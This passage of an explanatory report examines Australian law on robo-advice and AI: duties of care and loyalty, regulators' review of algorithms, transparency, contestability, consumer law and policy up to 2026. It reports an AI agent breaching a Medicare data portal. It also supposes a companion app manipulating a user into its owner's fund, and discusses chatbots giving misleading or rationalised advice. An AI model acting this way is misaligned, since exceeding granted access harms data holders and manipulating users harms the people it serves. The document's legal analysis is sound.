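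ASIC's *Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools* reports that the regulator reviewed a sample of advice files and was concerned that the tools made inadequate inquiries about clients' objectives, finances and needs. Some recommendations conflicted with the client's goals or with other recommendations from the same tool. ASIC also doubted that Lime FS could monitor the advice properly. The release includes information on how worried clients can complain, but does not announce a penalty or compensation, or estimate how many people received poor advice. Because Lime FS closed the tools voluntarily, no court ruled on whether it had broken the law.

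The case shows that a regulator can find bad automated advice without reading the code, and can get a tool withdrawn without proving that anyone lost money. But ASIC relied on the best interests and appropriateness duties, so the case provides little evidence about whether reasonable care works as a separate standard. The faults were also fairly obvious because contradictory recommendations are visible in a single file, whereas Anna's file would probably have passed review.

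Paterson's preference for an open duty therefore seems right for judging what a firm did wrong but less convincing for preventing harm. A requirement to test matched pairs of clients could have exposed Anna's rule before launch, whereas an open duty relies on each firm to think of the test itself. Regulators could require such tests and keep the open duty for problems they did not foresee.

### Loyalty as well as care

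Legal scholars Degeling and Hudson argue that a robo-adviser can comply with the Corporations Act and still breach its fiduciary duty. They treat the company behind the software as the adviser, because it chose the questions, the paths through them and the possible results.

Degeling and Hudson's argument depends on what the tool does before it recommends a product. A platform might ask users to choose between life goals such as "security in retirement" and "nest egg", then steer anyone who picks the first towards superannuation. Degeling and Hudson call this "advice about advice". It may not concern a particular product or class of products, and if it doesn't, the statutory advice duties don't apply. But fiduciary duties come from equity, and courts applying equity look at the whole relationship.

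Degeling and Hudson rely on *Daly v Sydney Stock Exchange*, in which an inexperienced investor asked a stockbroking firm for advice. An employee told him to lend his money to the firm until it was a better time to buy shares, and said the firm was as safe as a bank. The firm was in serious financial trouble and later became insolvent. The High Court held that the firm owed him fiduciary duties because it had presented itself as an investment adviser and undertaken to advise him, and he had relied on its advice. Degeling and Hudson think the same features are usually present in robo-advice.

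The practical difference is that the statute lets a firm manage conflicts of interest, while a fiduciary breaches its duty as soon as there is a real possibility of conflict, unless the client has given informed consent. A platform that steers people towards superannuation because a related company runs a fund could therefore satisfy the statute and still breach its fiduciary duty.

Consent to a conflict of interest is difficult to obtain through software. The guide that users accept at the start contains only general information about fees and commissions, and the more specific statement of advice arrives after the software has steered them. In *Wingecarribee Shire Council v Lehman Brothers Australia*, a notice that the adviser "may also receive placement fees" wasn't enough. Degeling and Hudson add that a decision tree cannot adapt its disclosure to each client or answer questions. That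 point was stronger in 2018. A tool built on a language model can now do both, although its answers would still have to disclose the conflict fully.

They also suggest that a robo-adviser may face conflicts between its clients, for example if it recommends an investment in short supply to many people at once. This concern is more speculative and matters little for large exchange-traded funds.

Degeling and Hudson say that no standard of care can deal with the risk that an adviser will abuse its power, but Paterson includes self-interested advice among the risks that reasonable care must cover. These views can be reconciled, because a firm can owe duties of both care and loyalty. A firm that recommends its own suitable but expensive fund may have taken care and still been disloyal. In Anna's original case, the firm gains nothing from its bad rule, so only the duty of care helps her. Her case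 is also a problem for Ji (2017), who argues in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries* that robo-advisers can meet the duty of care and that American regulators should concentrate on loyalty.

### What regulators should examine

Neither duty gives a regulator the skill to check a robo-adviser. This is the main concern of Baker and Dellaert's *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry* (2018). They want regulators to be able to assess the algorithm that matches people with products, the data it uses, the way the robo-adviser presents choices, and the underlying computer systems.

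A regulator could ask the firm to explain the algorithm's model and intended outcome, justify the data behind it, and show how the tool handles difficult test cases. The firm would also have to explain how it measures success and which alternatives it rejected. These questions would probably have exposed the career-break rule. A regulator could also check whether a product's commission, or a proxy for it, affects the ranking, which is hard to do with a human adviser.

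The regulator should ask whether the tool has enough data about both products and customers, and what the firm does about gaps. Baker and Dellaert warn that people who rarely work with data tend to overestimate its accuracy, so an inexperienced regulator may accept a firm's assurances too readily.

How a tool presents choices needs separate attention because it can undo a fair ranking. In health insurance experiments that Baker and Dellaert cite, changing the order of the plans changed which ones people chose. Baker and Dellaert also worry about services that hand customers from software to a salesperson, who might steer them away from what the software recommended. They would require firms to record both what the software recommended and what the customer bought, and to explain any pattern in the differences. *Regulating robo-advice for consumers' financial decisions*, by Dellaert, Baker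 and Johnson, later returned to the relationship between the algorithm's quality and how a tool presents choices.

Baker and Dellaert expect a well-designed robo-adviser to outperform most humans at matching people with mass-market products, though they admit that assuming it is "well designed" biases the comparison in the robo-adviser's favor. Both had industry ties, Baker as co-founder of a company that makes insurance robo-advisers and Dellaert as a member of the supervisory board of an online insurance broker. These ties are a reason for some caution about their optimism, but their proposals would subject firms like these to more scrutiny.

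They also argue that, for now, regulators shouldn't hold software to a higher standard than people. This is compatible with Paterson's longer list of risks, because a firm can owe the same standard of care and still need different precautions, such as tests with invented clients, which are easy to run on software.

Baker and Dellaert's proposals are therefore compatible with both legal duties. A regulator could use the test results to identify careless design, and the check for commissions to identify disloyalty. But Baker and Dellaert also raise a problem that neither duty addresses well. If millions of people choose products using similar models, they may all be exposed to the same failure, even if each firm gives every client careful and loyal advice. A regulator would have to look across the whole market to see that risk.

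### Can contract terms narrow the duty?

Paterson gave a seminar in Hong Kong on "algorithmic advisers", which for her include comparison websites and chatbots as well as robo-advisers. According to the abstract from CUHK Law, the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, she used research on auditing and explaining algorithms to work out what reasonable care requires. She also considered how far contract terms can, and should, define the scope of the duty, which matters because a firm might try to reduce its obligations through its terms of use.

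In Australia, a firm can't simply exclude the duty, because section 12EB of the ASIC Act voids any term that excludes, restricts or modifies the statutory warranty of due care and skill. A term disclaiming responsibility for errors in the firm's risk profiles would therefore not defeat Anna's claim under the warranty.

The firm has more freedom to define the service. ASIC accepts that it can advise only on exchange-traded funds and leave out debt, tax and insurance. A term that describes the flaw itself, such as "we assess income stability only by months worked", is a harder case. The firm would say that Anna received the service it had promised. She could reply that it had offered personal advice on how to invest, and that the stability of her income was clearly relevant to that advice. Her argument seems stronger, because the best interests duty depends on the circumstances relevant to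 the advice, and a firm can't make them irrelevant by declining to consider them.

Fiduciary duties are easier to exclude by agreement, but Degeling and Hudson don't think robo-advisers can rely on excluding them. In *ASIC v Citigroup (No 4)*, the contract stated that the bank was not a fiduciary, and ASIC did not claim that a fiduciary relationship had existed before the parties signed. A robo-adviser, however, may have started advising a client before it presents its terms. In that case, asking the client to give up the duty could itself be a breach.

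Whether contract terms *should* be able to narrow the duty of care is a harder question. Narrow services are cheaper, and many of their users would otherwise get no advice at all. But people who can't judge the quality of advice also can't tell what they lose when a firm limits it. A reasonable compromise would let firms limit the topics they cover, but not the care they take within those topics. This compromise would be hardest to apply to budgeting apps, because their providers usually owe no best interests duty and the description of the service largely determines what a user can expect.

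## What would Paterson add to existing law, and does it extend to other AI?

Paterson and colleagues want the law to also require transparency, accountability and contestability from firms that offer automated financial advice. They take these requirements from AI ethics principles, voluntary statements about how to use AI responsibly. Most versions include transparency and accountability. The Australian government's version also includes contestability, which means that affected people, or others acting for them, can challenge an automated output and have it corrected.

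### Transparency

Paterson and colleagues want robo-advice firms to disclose what kind of technology produces the advice, particularly whether it uses machine learning or hand-coded rules, and how personal the advice really is. Ethics principles usually begin by asking firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but that would do little for a robo-adviser's customers, who know that it is automated when they choose it. The firm that advised Anna, the imaginary client with the career break, might have to write: "We use fixed rules to put each client in one of five groups. Everyone in a group gets the same portfolio." Paterson and colleagues worry that automation's reputation for objectivity and consistency makes people overconfident about the advice and more likely to act on it.

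They also want firms to explain which factors mattered in their recommendations, without having to publish their code. A firm could give weights for the main factors, use a simpler model where great accuracy isn't essential, or provide a counterfactual, which describes what change in the client's answers would have changed the result. Anna's might read, "If you had been in paid work for 36 of the past 60 months, we would have recommended 60 per cent in shares." A regulator would need more technical detail, such as the rule itself and the number of men and women whose profiles it lowered.

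Disclosure has a poor record in financial services and credit. Behavioural research has found that people rely on rules of thumb and don't make better decisions just because a firm gives them more information. Paterson and colleagues accept this, but reply that regulators need the information too, and that consumers depend heavily on regulators for protection.

This is a good argument for disclosure to regulators but a weak one for disclosure to consumers. Counterfactuals may help consumers more than most disclosure does. Anna can't judge whether 30 per cent in shares is right for her, but she knows that she has a permanent job, and the counterfactual shows her that the firm overlooked it. Explanations are therefore most likely to help consumers when the error concerns a fact about themselves, and would be little use against a hidden commission. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because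 they can easily write a plausible reason for a recommendation, whether or not that reason produced it.

### Accountability

Under RG 255, providers should already have someone who understands the algorithm and someone who can review its advice. Paterson and colleagues think a "human in the loop" adds little if the tool's design makes it hard for that person to question or control it. They also ask whether the person should check only for compliance with the existing advice rules or also for problems that arise from automation.

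They want firms to review their tools systematically, including any training data, how the tool is used over time, and its outputs. Their model is the audits that researchers increasingly recommend for automated decisions in government. At Anna's firm, a systematic review could expose the career-break rule, which checking her file alone would not, by comparing the portfolios of all clients with and without career breaks. It could then check whether those with breaks had actually lost income more often. The second check needs years of data, so a start-up would have to rely on outside evidence at first.

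Paterson and colleagues do not say how often a firm should carry out these reviews or whether the reviewer must be independent. Independence matters because a firm that reviews itself can choose what to measure.

### Contestability

Reviews will miss some errors, so people also need a way to challenge those errors afterwards. In earlier work that the chapter quotes, Lyons and others pointed out that little is known about what contesting an algorithm's decision involves, or whether the procedures for contesting human decisions would suit algorithmic ones. According to the chapter, two difficulties are that experts in the subject may not understand the technology and that a single tool can produce far more advice than anyone could review case by case.

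Unlike someone contesting a decision about a public benefit, a robo-adviser's client would argue that the advice was poor, didn't match what the firm had said about the tool, or broke the rules. Paterson and colleagues suggest that ombudsmen and regulators may be better placed than courts to handle these complaints, because they can examine the process that produced the advice without reopening every case.

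Australia already has a suitable body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). It is a free ombudsman scheme that licensed firms must join if they serve consumers, and it reports systemic problems to ASIC. Suppose the career-break rule lowered the profiles of 600 clients and only five noticed and complained. Treating each complaint separately would help five people, but if AFCA treated Anna's complaint as a sign of a systemic fault, the firm could correct the rule and rerun all 600 questionnaires. That is quick with hand-coded rules, but with a language model there may be no single rule to correct, and the firm would have to test a new version on the old cases.

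### Are the principles too vague?

AI ethics principles do not bind anyone, and critics find them too general to be useful. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that such principles are a poor substitute for laws, and that transparency does not produce accountability on its own. They write about the United States and want lawmakers to set substantive limits. In robo-advice, one such limit would be a ban on letting commissions affect recommendations, rather than a duty to disclose the commissions.

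Paterson and colleagues agree that the principles need legal rules behind them. They propose using the principles to spell out what firms' existing legal duties require. For example, a regulator could treat clearly explaining a tool's limits as part of giving suitable advice or acting in the client's best interests, and as necessary to avoid misleading claims. This proposal is a good answer to the complaint that the principles are not binding, but a less complete one to the complaint that they are vague, because someone still has to decide how detailed an explanation or an audit must be.

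The government's plans for the best interests duty may also make the new requirements harder to add. The most natural place for them is the open-ended last step of the safe harbour. If the government removes that step, a firm might be able to claim the safe harbour without auditing its tool. The principles would then depend more on the open-textured duty of reasonable care.

### Misleading AI

Paterson applied similar reasoning outside finance in *Misleading AI* (2023), a *Loyola Consumer Law Review* article about recommender systems, comparison sites, voice assistants and chatbots. These tools can mislead people about what they can do, how well they work and what they are, as when a chatbot passes for a person. Paterson argues that the broad bans on misleading conduct in most consumer laws can, in principle, deal with this, but that breaches may be hard to prove. She adds adaptivity to the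 problems of opacity, personalisation and scale, because a tool that changes over time could mislead a customer and then give a good answer when an expert tests it months later.

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) examined the general consumer statute, which applies across the economy. Under that statute, a business can engage in misleading conduct without intending to, even if it acted honestly and reasonably, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its chatbot generated false information.

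Omissions and subtle persuasion are harder to prove than false statements. Treasury gives the example of a business whose chatbot recommends appliances from its own range. Failing to mention a cheaper appliance sold elsewhere doesn't necessarily mislead a customer, but it may if the business let customers expect a comparison across all businesses. A customer would first have to discover that the cheaper appliance existed, and then show that it was reasonable to expect such a comparison.

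Treasury accepts that consumers may struggle to prove such cases, but concludes that the burden of proof "remains appropriate". This doesn't really answer Paterson's argument, since a customer who never suspects anything won't go to court, whatever the burden. Regulators have a better chance of proving these cases. In 2022 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which helps enforce the consumer law, won penalties against the hotel-comparison site Trivago because its algorithm's results had misled consumers. A traveller looking at one set of results would have had little hope of proving that. Paterson considers whether transparency and explanations could supplement the bans, and what role regulators should play in making them effective.

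### Undue influence

An AI assistant can also steer people without telling them anything false. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) discuss the equitable doctrine of undue influence, which protects people whose decisions were not truly their own because of someone else's influence. If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, for example, a court will presume undue influence and set the gift aside unless the solicitor shows that the client acted freely. The doctrine generally deals with influence between humans, but Paterson and Bant point out that AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes defined by humans without understanding them.

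Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every night for a year, then moves his savings, at the app's suggestion, into a fund run by the company that owns it. If a court treated the company as the one exercising influence, much as Degeling and Hudson treat the company behind a robo-adviser as the adviser, it wouldn't need to ask what the software intended. The company designed the app to win his trust and profited from the result. His claim would be much weaker if the app had recommended an unrelated fund, because the company would have gained nothing and the fund's manager might not have known about the conversations.

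Fiduciary law might protect him earlier. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a previous proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and user vulnerability based on trust. AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate all three. If the companion app's owner were a fiduciary, it would have to deal with its conflict of interest before recommending the fund.

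### Contracts for AI services

In a lecture in May 2026, Paterson discussed who should pay when AI makes a mistake. The University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026) describes her focus as "upstream" contracts between businesses, such as the one between an AI developer and a firm that uses its model. Paterson sought to show that contract law can respond to harms caused by AI in ways that are "doctrinally and normatively compelling", although some people worry that AI's unusual features will prevent injured parties from getting compensation.

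The Australian Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot, which then misleads the business's customers. The business is liable to those customers. But because its purchase cost less than $100,000, the law treats it as a consumer too, and it can claim against the supplier if the fault breached the guarantee that the service would be fit for its purpose. A robo-advice start-up that bought a language model on similar terms might have the same protection.

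The supplier will want to limit its liability, and Paterson considered its opportunities to do so when the risk of error is inherent in the AI. In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, Kim and Fortnow argue that, until there are industry-specific regulations, courts should not enforce take-it-or-leave-it contracts that alter the default rules of tort and commercial law. This argument is persuasive when applied to consumers and small firms, which can't bargain over the terms, but less so for a bank that negotiates its own contract, knows that language models make mistakes and can ask for a lower price.

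Paterson also discussed how government guidance influences firms' liability. The University of Melbourne's list of her publications includes a 2026 chapter, *Liability and Limitation for AI Services*, whose subtitle refers to the influence of "soft law standards". That influence could give voluntary principles some legal effect. For example, a court deciding what a careful firm would have done could look to Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which advises businesses on how to tell users about AI-generated content.

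British assessments differ on whether existing law is adequate. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law flexible enough to deal with accidental harm from AI, mainly through contract, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. But Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes significant legal gaps in four scenarios, including a legal-advice assistant that gives wrong advice and a companion that gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant. Both assessments could be right, because contract and negligence mainly compensate people for loss, and the companion's user may have no loss that a court could measure.

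### What carries over to general AI?

The law already requires a licensed firm that offers robo-advice to give appropriate advice in the client's best interests, so an auditor has a standard to apply and an unhappy client can complain to an ombudsman. Many other AI services have no licence, best interests duty or ombudsman.

Transparency extends fairly easily to general chatbots, because their makers can disclose what the chatbot does badly and whether anyone pays for its recommendations. Accountability is harder to extend because a robo-adviser does one job, while a general chatbot answers questions on almost anything. Nobody could audit all of its answers, but Bakshi and colleagues tested seven models on one kind of investment question, and a regulator could do the same for other subjects where mistakes could do serious harm.

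Contestability carries over least well to other AI. A person who loses money by following a chatbot's advice can complain to its maker or sue, but she can't take the dispute to AFCA unless the maker is a member. She would also have to establish what standard the answer should have met. The problem is more urgent with AI agents, which act for users as well as advising them, because an agent may already have bought shares by the time the user objects.

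### Paterson's views and Australian policy

Paterson was a member of the federal government's temporary expert committee on AI regulation in 2024, according to her Broad Institute biography. In September that year, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Her chapter with Miller and Lyons suggests a problem with limiting rules to those settings. It calls for careful regulatory attention "even in seemingly low-risk contexts", and uses financial advice tools as the example. Paterson's work on reasonable care and contract shows that she does not want to leave everything to new legislation, but she doesn't think existing law is enough by itself. The title of her 2026 book on AI mental health support refers to "the case for distributed networked regulation".

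In 2025 the Australian government dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act and chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Treasury's review supported that approach for consumer law, finding the Australian Consumer Law generally well adapted to AI. It suggested only targeted changes, such as clarifying whether AI products are goods or services and who counts as their manufacturer. In *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised to consult the states and territories on these "minor opportunities". But the review excluded the matching provisions for financial services in the ASIC Act, so its findings do not directly cover robo-advice.

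The Australian Government changed its approach in July 2026, when its *AI in Australia's interests* announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the government intends to legislate the standards in early 2027. The first proposals, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), concern large data centres and the training of advanced models.

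In November, ministers added plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These checks resemble the accountability that Paterson and colleagues want, but they concern safety and security, so a model could pass them and still give bad advice about superannuation.

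Other reforms are closer to her concerns. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals, as Neely explains. It is debatable whether this covers a recommendation that the client is free to reject. Even if it does, the disclosure would mostly repeat what robo-advice customers already know. Draft privacy legislation would go further by adding a "fair and reasonable" test. According to the Australian Government's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), this would stop companies from collecting more information than they need, or using it in ways people would never expect. That would help consumers, who must hand over data to get any automated advice.

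A bill introduced in April 2026 addresses manipulation. The Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Consultation on Draft Unfair Trading Practices Legislation* (2026) describes the earlier draft, which would ban conduct that unreasonably manipulates consumers, or distorts the environment in which they make decisions, and causes them detriment. If Parliament passes the bill, it will take effect on 1 July 2027. It might help the companion app's user without requiring him to prove undue influence, but a court would still have to decide when persuasion becomes unreasonable.

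Policy on AI agents is less advanced. In its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the Australian Government promises to examine consumer-law options for "agentic commerce", in which software shops or makes deals for people. In November the government was consulting on updating its laws for AI, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026). None of these announcements includes an ombudsman for people who rely on general chatbots.
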